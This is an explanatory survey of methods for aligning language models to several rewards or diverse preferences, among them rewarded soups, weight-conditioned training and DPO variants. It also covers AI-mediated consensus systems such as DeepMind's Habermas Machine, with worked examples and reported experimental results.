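A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To make a rewarded soup, a developer takes a model that already follows instructions, makes a copy for each reward, and trains each copy to maximize that reward alone. If $\theta_i$ is the list of parameters of copy $i$, the blended policy has the parameters

$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\theta_i,$$

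where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The developer tries several values of $\lambda$ on sample prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the user's own reward. The blend is the same size as a single copy, so unlike MPO's blended model it costs no more to run.

Blending the parameters of two networks can fail even when the networks behave identically. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a\times b$ gives the same outputs with parameters (1, 1) as with (−1, −1), but with their average, (0, 0), it always outputs zero. Large networks have many such equivalent arrangements of parameters, and two networks trained from different random starting points usually end up in different ones. Copies of the same model start from the same arrangement, and fine-tuning usually changes it only a little. Blending therefore needs a shared starting model, and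 it fails for networks trained from scratch.

Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses, which they mostly support with experiments. The first is *linear mode connectivity*. On every reward $R_k$, a blend should do at least as well as the weighted average of the original policies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

If one policy scores 10 for helpfulness and another scores 4, an equal blend should score at least 7. The second hypothesis is that for any policy on the Pareto front, some blend earns the same rewards. The front here includes only policies the same training procedure could reach.

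### Where a blend ends up

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and there are two rewards, $R_1=-\theta^2$ and $R_2=-4(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the first gives $\theta=0$ and training on the second gives $\theta=1$.

| Policy | $\theta$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on $R_1$ | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| Trained on equal reward weights | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.4 |
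| Trained on $R_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both $\theta=0.5$ and $\theta=0.8$ lie on the Pareto front, because between 0 and 1 any move that improves one reward harms the other. But for someone who cares equally about the two rewards, the equal blend is worse than using the second policy alone. The equal blend is the right choice for someone who puts 80% of their weight on $R_1$.

For rewards of the form $-\eta_i\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$, Rame and colleagues show that the best blend has $\lambda_i$ proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ measures how quickly reward $i$ falls as the parameters move away from its optimum. Here $\eta$ is 1 for the first reward and 4 for the second, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. In an image-captioning test, setting $\lambda=\mu$ came close to the best result, but in general a developer needs to check whether it does.

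With more parameters, the blends can miss the front altogether. Take two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the rewards

$$R_1=-a^2-9b^2,\qquad R_2=-9(a-1)^2-(b-1)^2.$$

The two trained policies are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their equal blend, (0.5, 0.5), scores −2.5 on both rewards. This is better than the average of 0 and −10, so the first hypothesis holds, but the second fails because (0.9, 0.1) scores −0.9 on both. The best compromise takes $a$ mostly from the second policy and $b$ mostly from the first, whereas a soup has to apply the same $\lambda$ to every parameter. Rame and colleagues prove an upper limit on this kind of loss, which this example reaches. The limit grows with how differently the two rewards depend on individual parameters.

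In one idealized case, blending is perfect. Suppose a policy's parameters are just the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each response, up to a constant. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy then says that policy $i$ has the parameters $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r_i/\beta$. Averaging these gives

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\lambda_i r_i,$$

which is the optimal policy for the combined reward with $\mu=\lambda$. The blend is then a geometric mean of the policies, as in MPO, so in D/M/S an equal blend would mostly return M. The parameters of a real network are not log-probabilities, but when two policies are close together, averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs. In the captioning test, averaging the outputs worked better, at twice the running cost.

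### Tests on LLaMA-7B

The main language experiments used a version of LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, that had been further trained to follow instructions. To save memory, Rame and colleagues trained only *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. For summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source.

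The researchers compared the soups with the baseline of one run per weighting by *hypervolume*, which they define as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With only two training runs, the soups did somewhat worse than the baseline on news (0.367 against 0.340) and about equally well on Reddit (1.176 against 1.186). In the remaining tasks, which included answering technical questions and writing film reviews, they compared the soups with a single policy trained on the average of the two rewards. The soups roughly matched this policy and scored above the straight line between the two original policies, as the first hypothesis predicts.

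The blended models still wrote fluent text. When summarizing a story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the policy trained for completeness mentioned that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared no-go zones, while the policy trained for faithfulness reported only panic and death. The summaries gradually lost detail as the weight shifted from the first policy to the second.

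These were fairly easy tests, with outputs of 16 to 32 tokens, or about a sentence. Outside summarization, the reward models all scored general answer quality and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Soups do worse as rewards diverge. In captioning, they did worse than the baseline when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others. A developer would expect groups that disagree to produce opposed rewards. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups will probably do less well when rewards are fully opposed, because training moves the policies further apart.

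A possible remedy is to include in the soup a policy trained on equally weighted rewards. This improved the Pareto front in captioning, which shows that the original blends fell slightly short of it.

### Personalized Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose conflicting rewards. They used three pairs of opposed instructions, such as concise or informative answers, which the later MaxMin-RLHF experiment also used. With GPT-4 as a simulated annotator, they trained one policy for each of the six preferences, starting from Tulu-7B. A user picks one side of each pair, for eight possible combinations, and the system averages the three matching policies.

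The main competing method was a single policy that received the three chosen preferences in its prompt. It was trained with reinforcement learning on all eight combinations to maximize the average of the three rewards. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, excluding ties, over 50 prompts and the eight combinations.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 (%) | Judged by crowdworkers (%) |
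|---|---|---|
| Original model, not told the preferences | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Original model, told the preferences | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Imitation of preferred responses | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Single policy trained on all combinations | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 ranked the soups first, but the 24 crowdworkers preferred the single trained policy. In direct comparisons between the two, the soups won 53% of the time with GPT-4 as judge and 44% with the crowdworkers. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also labeled the training data, but the crowdworkers judged how well responses fit assigned preferences, not which ones they liked themselves. The researchers also used the 50 test prompts to choose which version of each trained policy to keep, which may have slightly inflated those policies' scores.

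Soups are easier to extend than a single policy trained on every combination of preferences. When Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" styles, they trained two more policies for the soups but had to retrain the single policy on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then favoured the soups 59% of the time. With ten pairs of preferences, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations. But the comparison assumes that a single policy must be trained on every combination, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could learn to combine preferences from only a sample of the combinations.

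A bigger limitation is that the system never blends a preference with its opposite. It can combine "friendly" with "concise", but it doesn't blend "concise" with "informative". The experiment therefore shows that parameter averaging can combine different qualities, but not whether it can produce a response like M.

### One model that takes the weights as an input

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, score every response in a dataset with several reward models and write the scores into the prompt. The model learns to imitate each response given its prompt and scores, so a user can later ask for the scores they want. The method uses neither reinforcement learning nor blending. Few responses in the original data score well on every reward, so the researchers then have the model generate new responses to prompts that ask for high scores. They score these too, discard those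 that fall below a threshold on every reward, and train the model again on the rest.

Users state weights rather than scores, so the system has to convert them. In the version that Yang and colleagues mainly use, the target for reward $i$ is

$$R_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N,\\ r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With two rewards and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the prompt specifies the maximum score on the first reward and the middle of the range on the second. With equal weights, it specifies the maximum on both, even if no response can achieve that. In D/M/S, the prompt would specify a response worth 1 to both groups. No such response exists, so the model would have to guess which of D, M and S comes closest. In tests on assistant and summarization tasks, the method produced a better front than both rewarded soups and the baseline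 of one training run per weighting, using about 10% of that baseline's computing time.

*Conditional language policies* keep the averaging of parameters but make it part of training. In the method of Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a prompt and a random set of weights.
2. Blend the parameter sets with those weights, and generate a response from the blend.
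3. Score the response on the rewards, combined with the same weights.
4. Update all the parameter sets to make high-scoring responses more likely.

This approach trains the blended policies themselves, whereas a rewarded soup trains each policy separately. It can also let users adjust the strength of the KL penalty by mixing in some of the reference policy's parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested this on news summaries with small T5 models, using rewards for overlap with a human-written summary, factual consistency and general quality. With three rewards, soups did better when all the weight was on one reward, since the soup is then a policy trained for that reward. At intermediate weights, the version that blended all the parameters consistently beat the soups. Putting the weights in the prompt also beat the soups, but changing the weights then had less effect on the summaries. Copying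 only the model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, worked nearly as well as copying all the parameters and needed only 20% as much extra memory.

Wang and colleagues also prove that mixing separately trained policies can fail when the best policies for the individual rewards are too different. This could happen in the D/M/S example without a KL penalty, where one policy would learn to return only D and the other only S. Training would not encourage either policy to keep M likely, so a blend might never return it, even though M is best at equal weights. A policy trained at equal weights can try M and learn its value.

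*Multi-objective DPO* (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends DPO to several rewards. For two rewards with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=w_1r_1(x,y)+w_2r_2(x,y)+c(x),$$

where $c$ depends only on the prompt. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between two responses and solving for the first reward gives

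$$\Delta r_1=\frac{1}{w_1}\Big(\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-w_2\,\Delta r_2\Big).$$

MODPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons of the first quality and takes $r_2$ from a separate reward model. Suppose annotators judge one response more helpful than another 73% of the time, so that $\Delta r_1=1$, but that response scores 2 points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights, the difference in combined reward is $0.5-1=-0.5$, so training makes the more helpful response less likely relative to the other.

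This means each run takes less compute, but it doesn't produce a steerable model. Yang and colleagues point out that MODPO still needs a separate policy for each weighting. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) describes conditional DPO, which adds a requested level such as "helpfulness 5" to the prompt and applies the usual DPO loss, so one policy can learn to follow different requests.

### How soups compare with newer methods

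MOSLIM also puts requested levels in the prompt. Its reward model sorts each response into levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the policy gets a higher reward when the reward model finds the requested levels more probable. With the most detailed levels, the helpfulness scores were 2.00 for the baseline that uses a separate training run for each weighting, 2.60 for soups, 2.99 for Rewards-in-Context and 3.14 for MOSLIM. The order was nearly the same for the other qualities and for three simpler versions of the training data.

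Oddly, the soups did much better than a baseline trained directly on the combined reward, perhaps because the baseline runs were poorly tuned. Zhang and colleagues report two sets of scores for what appears to be the same version of their model, MOSLIM. These differ by up to 0.13 for honesty, about as much as MOSLIM's lead over Rewards-in-Context.

Soups did worse in Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, which introduces Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC). The "consensus" is among reward models, not people. Ordinary training on a weighted sum can stall when an improvement in one reward cancels a loss in another. PLC reduces the penalty for the loss if the other rewards gain. Let $A^k$ be the *advantage* for reward $k$, which measures how much better or worse than expected the policy's latest choice of word is. PLC trains on

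$$\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,A^k,\qquad m_k=2\sigma(-S_k/\tau)\ \text{ if } A^k<0 \text{ and } S_k\ge0,$$

where $S_k$ is the combined gain of the other rewards and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how sharply the penalty falls. Otherwise $m_k=1$.

The factor $m_k$ depends on how much the other rewards gain but not on how much reward $k$ loses. Suppose a choice has advantages of 0.3 and −2 on two equally weighted rewards. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.85, so training would discourage the choice. With $\tau=0.05$, which is in the range the researchers recommend, $m$ for the second reward is about 0.005 and the sum becomes 0.145. PLC would therefore encourage a choice that lowers one reward far more than it raises the other. Tan and colleagues intend such losses to be temporary and prove that the leniency fades over time, but they assume in the proof that the gains themselves die away.

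In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, another language model scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, with both goals weighted equally.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, more harmless | 3.57 | 8.71 | 6.13 |
| One reward, more helpful | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| Rewarded soup | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
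| Gradient-adaptive policy optimization | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

(Gradient-adaptive policy optimization looks for updates that improve all the rewards at once.)

If the soup was an equal blend of the two single-reward policies, as the method prescribes, its scores contradict the first hypothesis. The midpoints between those policies' scores are 4.68 for helpfulness and 8.59 for harmlessness, and the soup fell below both. It also fell below both midpoints on the reward models' scores. But PLC isn't a direct replacement for a soup, because its weights are fixed during training. Tan and colleagues used six sets of weights to trace a front, and a developer would need a separate PLC run for each set.

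The most recent comparison, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), uses newer models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its method, LambdaMix, gives each reward its own adapter and, like conditional language policies, trains the adapters together under changing weights. LambdaMix beat plain averaging and several more elaborate ways of merging separately trained adapters on two tasks, one trading helpfulness against harmlessness and the other trading correct mathematics against following format instructions. On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details, plain averaging remained competitive at some settings.

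On the first task with Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.8735. Hypervolume is the area that a method's results cover, so higher is better. The next best method, a policy with the weights in its prompt, had 0.7760, and every merging method scored lower. LambdaMix trained on 32,000 generated responses, compared with 64,000 for merging and 160,000 for five separately trained policies.

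Training under changing weights accounts for only part of this lead. A version of LambdaMix that trained only at equal weights reached 0.8203, so nearly half of the improvement over the prompted policy must have come from other features of the method. Training under changing weights mattered much more for control. With it, users could vary the helpfulness score over a range of 1.93 points by changing the weights afterwards, compared with 0.12 points in the equal-weights version.

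Each of these three comparisons comes from researchers promoting a rival method, who had less reason to tune the soups carefully. But soups did worse than other methods in all three, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is because nobody trains a soup at the blending weights people use. Soups still make sense when the policies already exist or when a developer expects to add new rewards often.

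### Attributes, people and weights

Nearly all the rewards in these experiments measure qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, humour or faithfulness, so disagreement means that people give different weights to the same qualities. LoRe's basis rewards rely on the same assumption, but here a developer chooses the qualities in advance.

A developer could use reward models for groups of people instead, including the members of a calibrated set. In D/M/S, let the first group's reward have weight $w$ and the second group's $1-w$. The combined rewards are

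$$D:\ w,\qquad M:\ 0.7w+0.7(1-w)=0.7,\qquad S:\ 1-w.$$

M is best when $w$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, D is best above that range, and S is best below it. A developer who must serve both groups with one policy can therefore choose M even when quite unsure about the right weight. Small changes in $w$ matter more near the edges of the range. With $\beta=0.1$ and the usual even reference policy, the ideal policy returns D 26% of the time at $w=0.6$ and 73% of the time at $w=0.8$.

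The result can differ when the rewards measure qualities. Suppose the developer has one reward model for detail, which gives D, M and S scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and another for brevity, which gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The combined rewards are now $w$, 0.5 and $1-w$, so M is never strictly the best and only ties with the other two at equal weights. No setting would reliably produce M for a user who prefers it, because neither reward represents a preference for medium length. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums of the chosen rewards cannot express every human preference, and suggest adding new and more varied rewards over time.

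The weights also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the second group's rewards were twice as large, M would be best when $w$ lies between 0.46 and 0.82. There are several ways to put the rewards on a common scale, and the weights still depend on which one is used. Karouzos and Aletras found that standardizing each reward improved the front for all four models on the helpfulness task, for two of four on the mathematics task, and for neither of the two models they tested on rewriting.

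Users therefore have to find weights that have no natural unit. The selection step in rewarded soups assumes that the user's true reward is available to score sample outputs, but a real person can only read the outputs and react to them. Users could try different settings, or a system could estimate their weights from a few comparisons, as LoRe does. Moving a slider toward an objective can also lower the score for that objective. With LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, one of the ten steps toward more weight on helpfulness lowered the average helpfulness score. The prompted policy had three such reversals for helpfulness and two for harmlessness.

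Some weights affect people other than the user who sets them. If harmlessness is one of the rewards, a user can set its weight to zero, and Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. Rame and colleagues also favour personalization within limits. Somebody still has to choose those limits for all users, who may disagree about the limits as much as about the responses.

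## Statements ranked by a group's predicted votes (the Habermas Machine)

Consensus ranking is meant for choices that can't be left to each user. For example, a rule about which requests a chatbot must refuse applies to everyone, including people who would have chosen a different rule. In the best-known consensus ranking system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model writes candidate texts and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them.

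### Drafting for a particular group

The method grew out of an earlier DeepMind project. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to write statements that a small group would endorse. UK residents in groups of four or five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The training loop had three steps:

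1. Chinchilla drafts 16 statements from the group's opinions. A reward model and a social welfare function select the best drafts, and participants rate these from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agree. (In the first round there was no reward model yet, so participants saw unranked drafts.)
2. The researchers fine-tune Chinchilla on drafts with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignore agreement at this step, so that the drafts keep taking different positions.
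3. They train the reward model on the agreement ratings, converted into pairwise comparisons. Its input is the question, one person's written opinion and a draft, and its output is a score for how much that person would agree.

The researchers ran the loop twice, with 1,524 participants. This reward model learns about a person from a paragraph of text, rather than from past choices as VPL and LoRe do.

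The welfare functions came from a single family. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, the value of a draft to the group is

$$W_\rho=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\rho}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ measures aversion to inequality. At $\rho=0$ this is the average, at $\rho=1$ it becomes the geometric mean, and as $\rho$ grows it approaches the minimum. Suppose two people would rate one draft 6 and 2, and another draft 3.8 each. The average favours the first draft (4 against 3.8), while the geometric mean (3.5 against 3.8) and the minimum (2 against 3.8) favour the second. In the D/M/S example, every rule in the family picks M.

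With real groups, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to average agreement or to that of the most reluctant member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. The 16 drafts, all from one model, may also have been too similar for the rules to select different ones.

Groups preferred the trained system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model given only instructions or examples, without fine-tuning, more than 70% of the time. About half of the questions split the group, and on 41% of these the system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which added 0.40 on the scale of the researchers' regression, while ranking the drafts added 0.12.

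The researchers also checked whether the statements reflected the group or just sounded sensible to anyone. For some statements, they left out one or two of the five opinions without telling the group. The excluded members agreed with these statements less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The system was therefore using what people wrote. The gap in agreement was modest, perhaps because other members had often expressed similar views.

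An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the divisive questions shows that a consensus statement can omit a change most participants wanted. One participant wanted lower speed limits. A second thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. A third was mostly content with the current limits. The system's statement described current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement and more education about fast driving, but not for any lower limits.

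### From opinions to a revised statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the welfare function with a vote and added a round of criticism. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

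1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scores every candidate for every participant, which gives a predicted ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one candidate. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several finalists, usually four.
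5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the same voting rule selects the winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to draft revised statements, and the group votes again. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants never talk to each other. The system acts as a caucus mediator, who meets each side separately before proposing a text.

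### The vote alone would pick D

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which several organizations, including the Debian software project, use for internal elections. It starts from head-to-head votes between candidates. A *path* from one candidate to another is a chain of majority wins, and its strength is the smallest number of votes for the winner in any of those wins. The method elects a candidate whose strongest path to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back.

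In D/M/S, D wins both of its head-to-head votes, so no path leads back to it and the method elects it. The method elects any Condorcet winner for the same reason, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists this as one of the method's properties. Replacing the welfare function with this vote therefore changes the result from M to D.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) defends replacing a welfare function with the Schulze method. Like MaxMin-RLHF, a welfare function needs a common scale for different people's preferences and rewards people for exaggerating them. The Schulze method also has a practical advantage when a language model writes the candidate statements, because near-identical drafts don't split the vote if everyone ranks them next to each other.

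Any common ground must therefore come from the drafts. A compromise can beat the majority's favourite only if some of the majority prefer it. In a group of five split three to two, a draft that the whole minority prefers needs one supporter from the majority. If the split is four to one, it needs two. M cannot win in our example because no D-lover prefers it to D. But a new draft that opened with a short answer and put the details below might win. If all the S-lovers preferred it to D, it would need just over a sixth of the D-lovers to beat D.

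Critiques help because they give the drafting model information about what the losing side objects to most. The drafting model also limits the outcome, since people can only vote for statements it writes. The original system ensured that the 16 drafts were not identical, but had no other mechanism for making them representative of the group.

### A veto for minorities

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that a system meant to find common ground should use a different test, the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share $t$ of the population can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those make up more than a share $1-t$ of all the alternatives. A larger group therefore needs fewer alternatives to block a statement.

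With D, M and S equally common among the drafts, only M survives:

| Response | Group with the strongest objection | Share of drafts the group prefers | Share needed to block | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | The 40% | 67% | More than 60% | Yes |
| M | The 60% | 33% | More than 40% | No |
| S | The 60% | 67% | More than 40% | Yes |

The result depends on both the drafts and people's preferences. If half of the drafts were versions of D, the 40% would prefer only the other half and could no longer block D. A 30% minority couldn't block D even with equal shares. Chooi and colleagues accept that somebody has to choose a distribution of drafts that the voters find reasonable.

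They also object to the property that made the Schulze method attractive, its treatment of interchangeable statements as a single option. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral summaries that everyone finds interchangeable and one statement that insults a minority. Under the Schulze method, the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it to the summaries. Under the veto rule, even a small minority could block it because it is only one of the 100 drafts.

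To see how often this matters, the researchers had GPT-5 mini simulate 100 voters and write 100 statements on each of six political topics. They measured how far each winning statement was from the veto core, where 0 means that no group could block it. On abortion, the average was 0.001 for a veto-based rule, 0.008 for the Borda count, 0.011 for the Schulze method and 0.061 for a statement picked at random. The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule on every topic, but its winners were usually close to the core. The main objection to it is that it provides no guarantee for an unusually divided group.

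The drafting model mattered more when the voters were unusual. Among simulated conservatives, a GPT model's statements on abortion scored 0.278 (lower is better) when it was given no information about the voters. Describing the voters to the model reduced this to 0.107, still far worse than the veto rule's 0.001.

### What happened in the groups

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with a total of 5,734 UK residents. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

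Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority view. The mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their work after critiques, so the result shows that the system can compete with a motivated amateur at writing a first statement.

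Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised winner to the initial winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into it. To rule this out, the researchers gave another 50 groups revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which used the groups' critiques. Participants ranked the statements from the version that used their critiques higher.

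The simulated election's contribution is less clear. In the 2022 project, ranking the drafts helped less than fine-tuning did, but Tessler and colleagues (2026) credit the reward model and the vote with most of the Habermas Machine's success. If they are right, even a majoritarian vote is useful for choosing among drafts that already attempt a compromise.

People's own positions also moved. The researchers measured *group agreement* as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so this is roughly one net change of side in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share with all members on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

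Group agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so reading other people's views doesn't explain the convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the benefit may come from this style of mediation, whether a person or an AI writes the statement.

### Majorities and minorities

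To measure whose views went into a statement, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a vector. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence rejecting the proposal to one supporting it, and placed every opinion and group statement along that line. They then estimated which weights would make a weighted average of the members' opinions match the group statement.

Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first winning statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A likely explanation is that the first statement favors the majority's view, the minority objects, and the revised statement is somewhat closer to the minority's view.

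This is good evidence that the system did not simply write down the majority's view, but weaker evidence that it was fair. Positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how people had rated the proposals. The weights are also averages over many groups, so some minorities may have had almost no influence. Opinions still drifted toward the majority overall, with the initial majority growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority growing in 20% to 26%.

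The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom the nonprofit Sortition Foundation recruited to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Group agreement rose about as much as before.

Opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence of a shift was weaker for the questions on national pride, a higher minimum wage and net-zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

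Since every group used the same system, a political slant in its statements could have caused these shifts. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction its members moved. This makes slant a less likely cause but doesn't rule out a small effect. The assembly also had no expert testimony, which real assemblies usually include, and the system cannot check facts, so a group statement may repeat a false belief that participants share.

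### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may be the wrong goal when a population really is divided. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, produce a *slate* of $k$ statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the people. Their method uses a language model for two tasks, predicting how a person would rate any statement and writing a statement that suits a given set of people. With $n$ people, it works as follows:

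1. Among the people not yet represented, find the $n/k$ people and the statement for which the lowest rating within that group is as high as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set those people aside.
3. Repeat until the slate has $k$ statements.

If the language model did both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement can be assigned the same number of people without leaving a neglected group of $n/k$ or more. A group is neglected if all its members would rate the same other statement at or above a certain level but rate their assigned statements below it.

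The size of the slate determines whether a compromise appears. With 100 users who have the D/M/S preferences and a slate of two, the method first picks D and sets aside 50 of the 60 people who love it. The other 10 must share a statement with the 40 who love S, and the best one for that group is M. With a slate of five, each statement serves 20 people, so D appears three times, S twice and M not at all.

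Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 US residents, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and surveyed 100 other residents, assigning 20 to each statement. Of those surveyed, 84 considered their views "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and only one chose a rating below "well". These ratings are high for such a divisive topic, but the five statements do not settle which position a government or developer should adopt.

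The guarantee assumes perfect predictions, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker one in *Generative Social Choice* that declines gradually as the language model's errors grow. They also limit the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. If 90% of people hold one view, statements of that view must fill 90% of the space, so two equally long statements can't make a 90–10 split look even. Their system outperformed four simpler methods on drug reviews and on comments from an online consultation.

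### Can a model vote for people?

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers what people want instead of asking them. Participants vote on the finalists, but only after predicted votes have eliminated 15 of every 16 drafts. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person may never see the draft they would have liked best. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues acknowledges that such errors could mostly affect people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. It suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted votes, and asking follow-up questions when the predictions are uncertain.

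Evidence on the accuracy of these predictions is mixed. In the abortion study, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. For each person, it had long answers to several questions and ratings of four other statements. The Habermas Machine has only a paragraph from each person, although Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained reward model did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model.

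Flechtner (2026) is more doubtful in *The Deliberative Deficit*. He cites a study of 54 language models in which the models' answers to policy surveys fitted human patterns of reasoning less well than people's own answers did. But those models had no special training and were not given a particular person's opinions, so the study provides little evidence about a reward model trained to predict individual votes.

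### Agreement without much content

People agree most easily on statements with little content. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements informative, but the groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede that seeking endorsement from a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. One proposed solution is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and then combine the statements in two further rounds. People could check the result at each level. But a view left out of every table's statement could not be restored unless participants could also criticize the final text. The researchers have not tested this proposal.

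Minorities may also be represented less well in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined language models' summaries of 1,000 opinions. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. The summaries weren't chosen by a simulated election, as the Habermas Machine's statements are, but the result suggests that the proportional weights found in groups of five may not hold in larger groups. Participants' time also limits how far such systems can scale. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, observes that participants in systems like the Habermas Machine must still find time to read, write and come back.

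Flechtner's main criticism is that endorsement cannot show how people reached agreement. They may have thought through one another's reasons, or the system may have found wording that each of them could tolerate. He recommends testing whether members come to share an understanding of how their reasons bear on the options, even if they still disagree about what to do. The comparison with groups that only read each other's opinions partly answers this criticism, because mediation changed people's positions when reading alone did not. But persuasive wording could also have changed their positions, and on 60% of questions, participants reported no change in their view.

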